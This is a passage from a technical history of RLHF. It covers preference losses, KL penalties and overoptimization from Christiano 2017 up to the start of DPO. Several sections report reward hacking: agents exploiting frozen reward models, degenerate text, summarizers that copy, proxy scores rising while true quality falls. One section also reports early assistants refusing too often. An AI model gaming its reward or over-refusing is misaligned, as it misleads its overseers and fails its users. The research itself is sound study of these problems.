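Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, instead wanted to train agents for tasks where nobody could write down a reward. Their agents started from random behaviour, so there was no trained model worth staying close to. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the clip in each pair in which better things happened. A reward model learned from these choices while the agent trained on that model's output.

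An agent needs a reward at every step, but the contractors judged whole clips. Christiano and colleagues connected the two by adding up the rewards within each clip and applying the Bradley–Terry model to the totals:

$$\hat P(\text{clip 1} \succ \text{clip 2}) = \frac{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)+\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^2_t,a^2_t)}$$

Here o and a are what the agent observed and did at each step t. If one clip earns 0.1 at each of 20 steps and the other contains a single event worth 1, the totals are 2 and 1, and the formula gives a 73 per cent probability that a person will choose the first clip. They noted that using a sum means assuming people don't care when in the clip something happens. They cited Bradley and Terry, Luce's choice rule and the Elo ratings of chess to justify the formula. They reported no check like Bradley's, in which many people judge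 the same pair.

Contractors could also answer "tie" or "can't tell". The method discarded "can't tell" answers and counted a tie as half a vote for each clip, which pulls the two totals together just as one vote for each clip would.

The instructions to contractors could produce preferences that fixed scores cannot represent. Contractors comparing two clips of a hopping robot were told to prefer the one in which it moved further to the right, and to go by height if the two were roughly tied. Suppose three clips show it moving 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 metres, and the shorter the distance, the higher it hops. If a difference of 0.1 metres counts as a rough tie and 0.2 does not, the contractor prefers the first clip to the second and the second to the third because of height, but the third to the first because of distance. Tversky designed his gambles to produce this same pattern. It is unknown whether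 it came up often enough among the contractors to matter.

Christiano and colleagues did change the logistic curve in one respect. They assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, so the probability they fitted was

$$\hat P' = 0.9\,\hat P + 0.05$$

which never falls below 0.05 or rises above 0.95. Their reason was that people make some mistakes however obvious the better clip is, whereas the logistic curve predicts almost none when the gap is large. The change matters most for such mistakes. Suppose one clip leads by 5 points and the contractor presses the wrong key. Under the plain logistic loss, that label pushes the two scores together with a force of 0.99, nearly the maximum of 1. With the error term the force is 0.11. Strictly speaking, then, the link function in this founding paper of RLHF was not the logistic curve.

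They trained an ensemble of three reward networks, each on a different random sample of the labels, and averaged their outputs. To collect more labels, they showed people the pairs of clips on which the networks disagreed most.

On eight simulated robot tasks, the method used 700 human labels and nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning that had access to the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human labels. The agent learned most of the games and beat the ordinary method at Enduro, a driving game, where contractors rewarded any progress towards passing another car, but it never got past the first level of Q*bert. The researchers also taught a robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody had a reward function, with 900 of their own labels in under an hour. They estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labelling at the US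 minimum wage.

### What the six ablations compared

An ablation is an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system to see what that part contributes. Christiano and colleagues ran six:

- They picked clip pairs at random instead of by disagreement.
- They trained one reward network instead of three.
- They collected all labels at the start of training instead of throughout.
- They removed one of the safeguards against overfitting.
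- They showed single frames instead of clips (robots only).
- They fitted the reward model to the true total score of each clip, by regression, instead of to comparisons.

Only the last of these bears on the logistic loss. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better than scores, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much that the scores were hard to predict. On the Atari games, where the researchers had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither approach was consistently better. This is evidence for learning from comparisons, but not for any particular curve for turning a score gap into a probability, because every run that used comparisons used the same one. None of the six removed the 10 per cent error term.

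The ablations used a simulated labeller that always chose the clip with the higher true score. Its choices therefore did not follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the worse clip sometimes wins, but the logistic loss worked anyway. The researchers treated the formula as a convenient way to get scores into the right order. They rescaled the rewards to a fixed spread before passing them to the agent because they considered the scale arbitrary. Under a literal reading of the Bradley–Terry model, only the zero point is arbitrary. A gap of 1 between two scores means that the higher-scoring clip has a 73 per cent chance of being chosen, and rescaling the scores changes the gap that corresponds to that probability.

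The most striking failure came from collecting all the labels at the start. The reward model was then trained only on the behaviour of an untrained agent, and it captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the agent changes. Their method did not penalize the agent for moving away from a reference model, so fresh labels were its main protection against overoptimization.

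The same groups tested that protection a year later. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. In three of nine games the new agents found loopholes, and the predicted reward rose while the true score collapsed. When labelling continued, the researchers saw only temporary lapses of this kind. They dropped the ensemble because choosing clips by disagreement was no better than choosing at random and slowed training. They kept the error term, which assumes that 10 per cent of answers are random. Half of those are right by luck, so the term implies mistakes on 5 per cent of pairs, while their contractors made mistakes on 5 to 10 per cent. They also noted that comparing a clip worth 10 points with one worth 11 produces the same label as comparing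 10 with 100, so the model can learn the size of a difference only indirectly, from other pairs that fall in between.

Researchers working on text already knew of other losses. In *Reward Learning for Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Extractive Document Summarisation*, Gao, Meyer and colleagues (2019) described the logistic loss alongside regression and two margin losses. The simpler margin loss, max(0, 1 − gap), is zero once the preferred summary leads by 1, and it requires no assumption about how often people will choose that summary. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) used human ratings of 2,500 news summaries to train reward models in two ways, by regression on the ratings and with the logistic loss on pairs. The logistic loss generally gave better rankings. The experiment repeated the 2017 comparison on a new kind of data, again without testing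 another link function.

### The method moves to language

At OpenAI, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) combined the three assumptions in one training method in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They trained GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, to continue passages from novels in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarize news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail or posts from Reddit.

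Labellers saw four answers at a time and chose the best, which spread the effort of reading a long article over more answers. If b is the chosen answer, the loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x,y_i)}}$$

The four-way loss applies Luce's choice rule to four answers, so it is open to Debreu's objection about near-duplicates. Suppose a labeller likes a joke and a compliment equally, and the four answers are one joke and three versions of the same compliment. The labeller picks the joke half the time and each compliment a sixth of the time. Fitting the loss to these choices makes the joke three times as strong as any one compliment, which implies that it would win 75 per cent of direct comparisons with that compliment, when the true figure is 50. Ziegler and colleagues did not compare the four-way loss with pairs.

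Their formula has no error term, and they give no reason for leaving it out. The omission may have mattered less than it would have for the games, because the term has most effect when one answer is far ahead, and few of these choices were clear-cut. When two of the researchers judged the same four answers, they picked the same one about 60 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for random choice. Agreement among the hired labellers was lower, at 38 per cent for cheerful continuations and 46 per cent for summaries of Reddit posts, according to the appendix. (The main text gives the same two figures for agreement between the researchers and the labellers.)

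Ziegler and colleagues first asked labellers for ratings from 1 to 10, but dropped this because two good labellers would use the scale differently and because ratings drifted as the model changed. They were also uneasy about asking for one overall judgment. A summary can be inaccurate, ungrammatical, incomplete or repetitive, so a labeller choosing among four flawed summaries must weigh one fault against another. The researchers suggested asking people to describe what was wrong with a summary instead, since two people who disagree about its worst fault may still accept each other's criticisms. But the experiments reduced every judgment to a single score.

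### The best policy under the penalty

Ziegler and colleagues cited *Sequence Tutor* for the KL penalty and gave three reasons for using it. The penalty encourages variety, as an entropy bonus would. It keeps the model producing the kinds of text for which the reward model is valid. It was also part of the goal in the style tasks, where labellers judged only the style and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

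They also stated the policy that the penalized objective favours. To derive it, take a single prompt and write Z for the sum of π_ref(y)e^(r(y)/β) over all answers y. Define

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Putting this expression for the reward into the objective cancels π_ref:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big]=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

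The first term on the right does not depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only optimal policy.

In one example, three answers have reference probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and rewards of 0, 1 and 3. At β = 1, multiplying each probability by e^r gives 0.70, 0.68 and 1.00. Dividing by their sum, 2.38, gives new probabilities of 0.29, 0.29 and 0.42. At β = 0.5, the multipliers are 1, e² and e⁶, and the third answer's probability rises to 0.89.

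| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | KL divergence | Average reward | Average if answer 3 is really worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| β = 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 1.55 | 0.29 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 2.37 | 2.74 | 0.08 |

The last column shows what happens if the reward model has badly overrated the third answer. At β = 1, the true average is still slightly higher than the reference model's, because the second answer has also become more common. At β = 0.5, it falls to a third of its starting value, although the measured reward has risen nearly sevenfold. A suitable β can therefore limit the damage from a faulty reward, but it can't be found from the formula alone because it depends on how wrong the reward model is.

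Adding the same amount to all three rewards would leave the probabilities unchanged, because Z would grow in proportion. The penalty therefore suits the Bradley–Terry model, which also depends only on gaps between scores. Direct Preference Optimization later used the formula in reverse, to calculate a reward from a trained model.

No computer can calculate Z, because it is a sum over all possible texts. Ziegler and colleagues therefore estimated the best policy's reward in a simple case by drawing many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them. After two million practice continuations, their trained model's reward was still well below this estimate, but longer training closed most of the gap. Their main experiments also used two million continuations, so the formula probably described the goal of that training better than its result.

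### Setting the strength of the penalty

Runs with the same β but different random starting points sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target distance for some experiments and let a simple controller adjust β:

$$e_t=\mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t,\rho)-\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\Big),\qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t(1+0.1\,e_t)$$

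Here ρ denotes the reference model, and "clip" keeps the error between −0.2 and 0.2. If the target is 10 and the model has drifted to 15, the error of 0.5 is clipped to 0.2 and β rises by 2 per cent. If the model is at 9, β falls by 1 per cent. The controller made runs easier to compare, and versions of it remain in current code.

The targets were 10 nats for cheerful text and 6 for descriptive text. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence when it is calculated with natural logarithms.) If the reference model gives an answer once in 22,000 times, a model that always gives that answer is 10 nats away. For an answer the reference model gives once in 400 times, the distance is 6 nats. The summarization tasks used a fixed β of 0.1 for news and 0.03 for Reddit posts. The researchers did not report how they chose these numbers or how human judgments changed with them. They did plot reward against distance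 for an artificial task in which a program scored the text, and noted that larger distances brought higher rewards and less natural writing.

### Samples without the penalty

Ziegler and colleagues cited a table of samples in their appendix as evidence that the penalty was necessary. It gives three passages from novels, each continued twice by each of three models. The unmodified model writes ordinary prose. The model trained without a penalty writes the same thing all six times: "!! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" A third model, trained with an entropy bonus instead of the penalty, produces more varied nonsense, much of it containing the words "Love this ride".

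The reward in this demonstration came from a program rather than from people. The researchers had trained the program on Amazon product reviews to tell favourable ones from unfavourable ones, but not to judge whether text made sense. It rated both kinds of nonsense as 99.97 per cent likely to be favourable. The researchers had relied on the penalty alone to keep the text coherent, so removing it left nothing in the training to discourage nonsense.

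The samples show that a language model can exploit a narrow reward completely and that variety alone does not prevent this, so the penalty must do more than act as an entropy bonus. But the table does not include a model trained on human labels without a penalty, a weaker penalty, a run stopped early, or another way of measuring distance from the reference model. Labellers who saw such nonsense would presumably have rejected it, and a reward model that kept learning from them might have learned to reject it too.

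In July 2019, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested the effect of a KL penalty on chatbots in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. They trained the chatbots on about 14,000 recorded exchanges, with rewards for asking questions and for signs of enjoyment such as cheerful replies and laughter. Without the penalty, the chatbot asked a question at every turn and always used the maximum of 30 tokens. Ninety paid workers rated each chatbot from 1 to 7 on five qualities. The totals came to about 14 out of 35 with the penalty and about 11 without it, a statistically significant difference.

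This is better evidence than the table of samples, but it comes from an unusual setting. The chatbots could not try out new replies during training, and under that restriction the learning algorithm tends to overestimate the value of replies missing from its data. The penalty counteracts this error, which can occur even when the reward is sound. In a footnote, Jaques and colleagues report that the penalized chatbots drew warmer reactions than the same model before reinforcement learning but were not rated higher for quality. The penalty had kept training from making the chatbots worse, but apart from the warmer reactions, training had not improved the conversation.

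A programming error at OpenAI showed that the penalty could keep text fluent without making it text anyone would want. One night, a bug reversed the sign of the reward while training still held the model close to natural language. Labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write only that, whatever the opening passage. Ziegler and colleagues described the output as "not gibberish but maximally bad".

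### Models that learned to copy

In the style tasks, training on 5,000 labels produced continuations that people preferred to the original model's 88 per cent of the time for cheerfulness and 86 per cent for description. In the summarization tasks, people preferred the summaries of a model trained on 60,000 labels to human-written ones 96 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 84 per cent for news. Ziegler and colleagues were rightly worried by the summarization results, because the model had learned to copy. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a summary of the work for general readers, reports that only 2.5 per cent of the sentences in the model's news summaries were new, compared with 97 per cent in the human ones.

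One advantage of copying is that a sentence copied from an article is usually true. The researchers checked 30 news summaries from the model and found 29 accurate, compared with 19 of 30 from a model trained to imitate human summaries. They still thought the human summaries captured the articles better, but the labellers disagreed. The labellers' instructions were to penalize inaccuracy and did not mention copying. OpenAI suspected that the labellers were saving time with the rule "if the summary copies, then select it."

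None of the three assumptions caused this failure or could have prevented it. The reward model had learned what labellers chose. The KL penalty did little to discourage copying, because GPT-2 already copied about 8 per cent of the sentences in its news summaries. By a rough calculation, always copying in a one-sentence summary adds 2.5 nats of KL divergence, which at β = 0.1 is a penalty of a quarter of a standard deviation of reward. Changing the starting point had a larger effect. When the same training began from the model that had learned to imitate human summaries, the result copied 30 per cent of its news sentences, but labellers liked those summaries less.

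Ziegler and colleagues blamed the quality of the labels, which they traced partly to collecting them throughout training. This approach had seemed worthwhile for summaries, because labellers preferred the results about two-thirds of the time over those of a model trained only on labels collected at the start. But labels had to come back within about half an hour, too fast for careful checks, and a fault in any part of the system stopped all of it. Ziegler and colleagues planned to collect labels in large batches from then on and to freeze the reward model while the language model trained on it. Ibarz and colleagues had seen agents persistently exploit a reward model only when it was frozen, so the new plan would rely more on the KL penalty to prevent exploitation.

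## 2020 to 2022: the recipe behind ChatGPT and the first measurement of the KL penalty

Between 2020 and 2022, three projects turned the 2019 method into a standard recipe. OpenAI built a summarizer and an instruction-following model, whose training method it reused for ChatGPT. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI researchers, built a chat assistant. All three kept the logistic curve, the single reward and the KL penalty, but Anthropic's penalty was one-fiftieth as strong as the summarizer's. In 2022, OpenAI researchers also measured the penalty's effect and found that it worked about as well as stopping training early.

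### Better labels for summaries

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. Labellers compared two summaries at a time instead of four, so the reward model used the pairwise logistic loss. The researchers did not explain why they switched from four to two.

They did explain the change in how they collected labels. In 2019 the labellers had rewarded copying, which the researchers did not want. This time the researchers trained the labellers, answered their questions in a chat room, and sent out comparisons in large batches, retraining the models between batches. On one subset of comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time. The copying problem went away, and people preferred the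 smaller model's summaries to the Reddit users' own 61 per cent of the time. Because the researchers introduced the batches and the closer supervision together, we can't tell from the results how much each contributed.

Labellers marked their confidence on a nine-point scale, but the loss used only which summary they preferred. According to the appendices of *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, labellers agreed with each other 72 per cent of the time, and taking the most common answer of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72 to 77 per cent. The researchers still usually collected one label per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons. Between 10 and 20 per cent of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool, so some pairs of summaries were judged by several labellers. The researchers used this overlap to check the labellers, not to test the Bradley–Terry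 formula.

They set the KL coefficient β to 0.05 and justified the penalty with two of the reasons from 2019, variety and the limits of the reward model. To test how the strength of the penalty affected quality, they trained summarizers with different values of β, using an earlier reward model, and asked labellers to compare the results with the Reddit users' summaries. Lowering β from 0.10 to 0.05 raised the divergence from the reference model from 3.8 to 19 nats. Light optimization improved the summaries. With further optimization, quality fell while the predicted reward kept rising, and eventually the summaries that the reward model scored highest were the ones people liked least.

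This was the first direct evidence from human judges that a language model can overoptimize a learned reward. It is weaker evidence for the penalty, because changing β also changes how far the model moves from its starting point. Snapshots from a single run without a penalty might have produced the same curve.

A second experiment suggested that KL divergence from the reference model was a poor measure of harm. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N summaries and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one, with no further training. The divergence is log N − (N−1)/N, which is only 5.2 nats even when N is 512. Reinforcement learning needed a larger divergence to reach the same average reward, but labellers judged the two sets of summaries about equally good.

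### InstructGPT and the ranking of several answers

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model from 2020, and called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's answers to requests from OpenAI's customers. Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

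To collect comparisons faster, the researchers asked each labeller to rank between four and nine answers to a prompt. They then split a ranking of K answers into K(K−1)/2 pairs and averaged the logistic loss over them:

$$\text{loss}=-\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\sum_{(w,l)}\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here y_w is the higher-ranked answer in a pair and y_l is the lower-ranked one. Nine answers give 36 pairs, and each answer appears in eight of them. When the researchers shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, the reward model trained on each answer up to eight separate times and overfitted in a single pass through the data. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step prevented this. It also reduced computation, because the model had to process each answer only once.

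The method treats one ranking of nine answers as 36 separate pairwise judgments. A labeller who ranks A above B and B above C has also ranked A above C, so a ranking can never contain a cycle, even if the same person would have preferred C to A in a direct comparison. The data format therefore removed one kind of evidence against fixed scores. Luce's rule instead treats a ranking as a choice of the best of the nine answers, then the best of the remaining eight, and so on. Ouyang and colleagues reported a comparison between shuffled and grouped pairs, both with the logistic loss.

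The labelling instructions encouraged ties between answers of similar quality, but the researchers dropped tied pairs before training. Christiano and colleagues had kept ties, counting each as half a vote for each side. With ties dropped, the reward model learns from labellers' clear preferences but not from their judgments that two answers are equally good.

Labellers agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time. A second group, who had produced none of the training data, agreed with each other 77 per cent of the time. To test whether the reward model had learned only its own labellers' tastes, the researchers split the labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy fell only from 72.4 per cent on the training groups to 69.6 per cent on the fifth. This is good evidence that one score could serve people from the same pool of contractors, but it doesn't show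 that the score would suit people with different values.

### Two tests of InstructGPT's penalty

Ouyang and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.02. In one of two tests of the coefficient reported in an appendix, labellers rated models trained with different values. Ratings were best at about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at 0 and 2. This is the best evidence from these years that people prefer the results of training with a penalty. But the researchers trained all their models for the same number of episodes, so the model with no penalty may have done badly because it trained for too long.

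The other test concerned the penalty's original purpose, which for Jaques and colleagues in 2017 was to preserve what a network had already learned. Reinforcement learning made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 at some standard tests, including reading comprehension. Raising the penalty's coefficient to 2, a hundred times the usual value, did not restore the lost performance and sharply reduced the reward. Mixing the original next-token training into the reinforcement learning largely did restore it, and the researchers used this method together with the penalty.

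### Anthropic's assistant and a nearly absent penalty

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained models with up to 52 billion parameters. Paid workers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. In some conversations they asked for help and picked the more helpful reply. In others they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply, which training then treated as the worse one. Anthropic later released comparisons from the project, and other developers widely reused them.

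Bai and colleagues did not select workers for agreement, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers only about 63 per cent of the time. The workers marked how strongly they preferred one reply to the other. The researchers discarded comparisons with the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight.

"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" (2022) used the logistic curve to turn score gaps into probabilities. To check these probabilities, it compared the share of pairs that the reward model ranked correctly at each size of gap with the share that the curve predicted. The match was very close for a model trained on helpfulness data alone, and slightly worse for one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data. This means that the score gaps accurately predicted how often workers would agree with the model's ranking,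 at least for replies like those in the data. The match is not evidence for the logistic curve over another curve, because training with a different curve would have spaced the scores to suit that curve. The check also does not test whether gaps add up.

Bai and colleagues questioned two of the defaults they used. They wrote that there was "no good reason" to use the reward model's score directly as the reward, and that it might be better, for example, to penalize very bad replies more heavily. They used the raw score because Stiennon and colleagues had, and did not explore alternatives, for simplicity. They set the KL coefficient to 0.001 and wrote that the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary". The divergence was typically below 100 nats, so the penalty rarely lowered the reward by more than 0.1 points. A gap of 0.1 points between two replies corresponds to workers preferring the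 higher-scoring one 52.5 per cent of the time.

The single reward caused the researchers more trouble. A reward model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa, so they trained one reward model on both. Refusing was an easy way for early assistants to score well on provocative prompts, and they recommended therapy to anyone who expressed even slight distress. The researchers partly fixed this by including more requests for help in the reinforcement learning. When one reward covers two aims, the mix of training data helps set the balance between them, even if nobody has chosen that balance.

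### What had gone since 2017

The three projects differed in how they collected judgments and in how strongly they penalized divergence.

| | Stiennon and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues | Bai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Summaries | Instructions | Conversation |
| Answers per judgment | 2 | 4 to 9, ranked | 2 |
| Labellers' agreement with each other | 72% | 73% | Not given |
| Labellers' agreement with researchers | 77% on one subset | Not given | About 63% |
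| KL coefficient | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Score cost of a 10-nat divergence | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Preference rate equal to that cost | 62% | 55% | 50.2% |
| Source of new labels | Large batches | Mostly answers from before reinforcement learning | Roughly weekly rounds |

The coefficients are comparable because all three projects left their scores on the logistic scale.

None of the three projects used the 2017 error term, which assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, and none explained the omission. Anthropic's calibration check offers some reassurance that it did little harm. If workers had made careless mistakes on 5 per cent of even the most obvious pairs, the reward model's accuracy would have levelled off near 95 per cent at large score gaps, below the logistic curve.

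The recipe also no longer used an ensemble of reward models. Ibarz and colleagues had dropped it in 2018 because it did not help them choose which clips to label. But an ensemble can also average out the mistakes of any one network, and their reason doesn't apply to that use. Stiennon and colleagues trained between three and ten reward models from different random starting points, but kept only the most accurate.

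Researchers had replaced continuous labelling with batches to improve quality, and Anthropic then brought back a version of the continuous approach. For about five weeks, Bai and colleagues collected comparisons from their newest assistants and retrained everything roughly once a week. In a controlled test, they trained one assistant on about 44,000 comparisons from the earliest models and another on the same number drawn equally from early, intermediate and recent models. Workers clearly preferred the second assistant. Collecting fresh labels therefore had better experimental support than most parts of the recipe.

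Researchers kept using some settings from earlier experiments. *REBEL* (2024), which introduced a later training algorithm, tested six methods on the Reddit task, all with a coefficient of 0.05. Using one value for every method keeps the comparison simple, but that value was chosen for earlier work.

### A reward model in place of people

Measuring overoptimization precisely takes far more human judgments than most researchers can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" reward model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher score as the better one. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and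 kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

Like those of the simulated labeller in 2017, the labels contained no noise and so did not follow the Bradley–Terry model. The researchers had tried drawing labels at random according to the gold model's confidence, but this gave noisier results. The gold model was a single score that OpenAI had fitted with the logistic loss, so the experiment assumed a single reward and could not test the logistic curve against human choices. It was, however, well suited to testing the KL penalty.

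Let d be the square root of the divergence from the initial model. Bai and colleagues had noticed that measured reward rises roughly in a straight line with d. For the gold reward, Gao and colleagues fitted these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The constants a and b differ between the two methods, and b is unrelated to the KL coefficient. If a is 1 and b is 0.5 in the curve for reinforcement learning, the gold reward peaks at a KL divergence of 7.4 nats and falls back to its starting level at 55 nats. For any positive a and b, the reward returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the divergence at which it peaks. For best-of-n, it returns at exactly 4 times that divergence.

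The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data up to the best of 1,000 answers, and its predictions held up to the best of 60,000. Larger proxies and more labels both raised the gold reward, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 labels hardly beat chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

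Random error in the proxy can explain only part of this pattern. If the measured reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal curves with mean zero, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{true}\mid\text{measured}=c]=c\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

With equal variances, half of every measured gain is real. True reward would rise more slowly than measured reward, but it would never fall. Gao and colleagues thought the fall came mainly from answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy might keep rewarding length after extra length had stopped helping.

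### The penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues then varied the KL penalty, using a language model and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given divergence, the gold reward was the same whatever the penalty, including when there was none. The penalty made the model settle at some distance instead of continuing to drift, which a developer could also achieve by stopping the run.

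The penalty did raise the proxy reward at a given divergence. This is expected, because the objective favors policies that gain more measured reward per nat. But the gold score did not rise with it, so the penalty widened the gap between measured and true quality. A developer who saw only the proxy would have thought the penalty had improved the model.

The researchers therefore set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments. They warned that the finding could be especially sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training. They had mostly used default settings, and had tested the penalty on only one size of language model and one size of proxy.

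Even with the penalty at zero, the reinforcement-learning algorithm limited each update. Gao and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), as the three earlier projects had. The model writes a batch of answers, and PPO then compares each token's new probability with its probability when the model wrote the batch. At the usual setting of 0.2, PPO gives no further credit for raising a good token's probability, or lowering a bad one's, by more than 20 per cent. The limit is relative to a recent version of the model, not the reference model, so changes can accumulate. A token that becomes 20 per cent more likely in each of ten updates ends up about six times as likely.

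This limit made the divergence from the initial model grow much more slowly. It may also have kept any one batch of misleading scores from changing the model much, which would have reduced the effect of the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues wrote that they did not know why PPO's limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty. Their result therefore shows that the penalty added nothing measurable to well-tuned PPO in their setting, but training may still need some restraint.

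The result is also more consistent with InstructGPT's human ratings than it first appears. If the penalty works like early stopping, then a full-length run without it should go past its best point and get poor ratings, as Ouyang and colleagues found. Both results indicate that something has to limit the model's drift. A direct test would have been to have people compare a model trained with the penalty and one stopped early at the same divergence.

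Bai and colleagues handled drift differently, by collecting new labels and keeping the penalty almost negligible. Gao and colleagues calculated that covering the same distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, should add b·d·log k to the gold reward. They assumed that the coefficients a and b stay the same from round to round, and left that for others to check.

### A Bayesian reason for the penalty

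The penalty had been part of the method for years when Korbak, Perez and Buckley wrote in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) that its motivation was "not widely understood". They proposed a justification that doesn't depend on flaws in the reward. Even if a reward function captured human preferences perfectly, a model trained only to maximize it should give the highest-scoring answer every time. For example, a model trained with a perfect judge of jokes would keep telling the same joke. They called this distribution collapse. They accepted that for tasks such as translation a user may want only the best answer, but argued that a full range of probabilities still helps, for instance by showing how uncertain the model is.

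With the penalty, the best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(r/β), as Ziegler and colleagues had stated in 2019. Korbak and colleagues recognised this as the form of Bayes' rule, which updates a prior belief in the light of evidence. For two answers A and B,

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}+\frac{r(A)-r(B)}{\beta}$$

The first term on the right is the prior, from the reference model, and the second is the evidence, from the reward. Training a network to match the updated distribution as closely as possible is a standard technique called variational inference. Under this interpretation, the penalty is part of the goal rather than an extra safeguard.

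The algebra is correct, and it means that even with a perfect reward there would be a reason to include a term like the KL penalty. But it does not show that the updated distribution is the one people want, because Korbak and colleagues took the reward model as given, and a faulty reward enters the formula as faulty evidence. They also acknowledged that their account offers little guidance on how to choose settings such as β.

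That gap matters because the values of β in use make the evidence overwhelmingly strong. Suppose the reference model gives answer B a million times as often as answer A. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the formula makes A as common as B if A's score is just 0.28 higher, which corresponds to labellers preferring A 57 per cent of the time. A model that reached this distribution would retain little of the reference model's tendency to avoid rare answers. If real models retain more, it is probably because training ended before they reached that distribution.

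Korbak and colleagues also argued from experience that minimizing divergence deserves the credit, because reinforcement learning without a penalty makes text degenerate, while methods that minimize divergence without reinforcement learning work well. Gao and colleagues' results count against the first claim, since their models improved for some time without a penalty and reached the same peak as models trained with one. The second claim supports a wider family of methods than the usual penalty. One alternative that Korbak and colleagues cited measures the divergence in the opposite direction, from the target distribution to the model, and performs comparably.

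The proof describes the goal of training with an explicit penalty, and a model reaches that goal only if training runs to completion. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a study of the risks of predictive AI, doubts that the proof extends to early stopping or to PPO's limit on updates, which had both worked as well as the penalty for Gao and colleagues. But the paper treats such proofs as only suggestive of what happens in practice, and gives more weight to the experiments.

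## 2023 and 2024: Direct Preference Optimization and the methods derived from it

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty describes the model that RLHF training should produce, but until 2023 developers usually tried to reach it by reinforcement learning. They had to train several networks, generate new answers throughout training and tune an often unstable algorithm. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) used the formula to avoid most of this work. Its method, DPO, trains the language model on preference pairs with a single loss function. That loss depends on all three default assumptions, so removing any of them requires deriving a new loss.

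### From the best policy to a loss

The KL penalty gives the best policy an explicit formula, and the derivation begins there:

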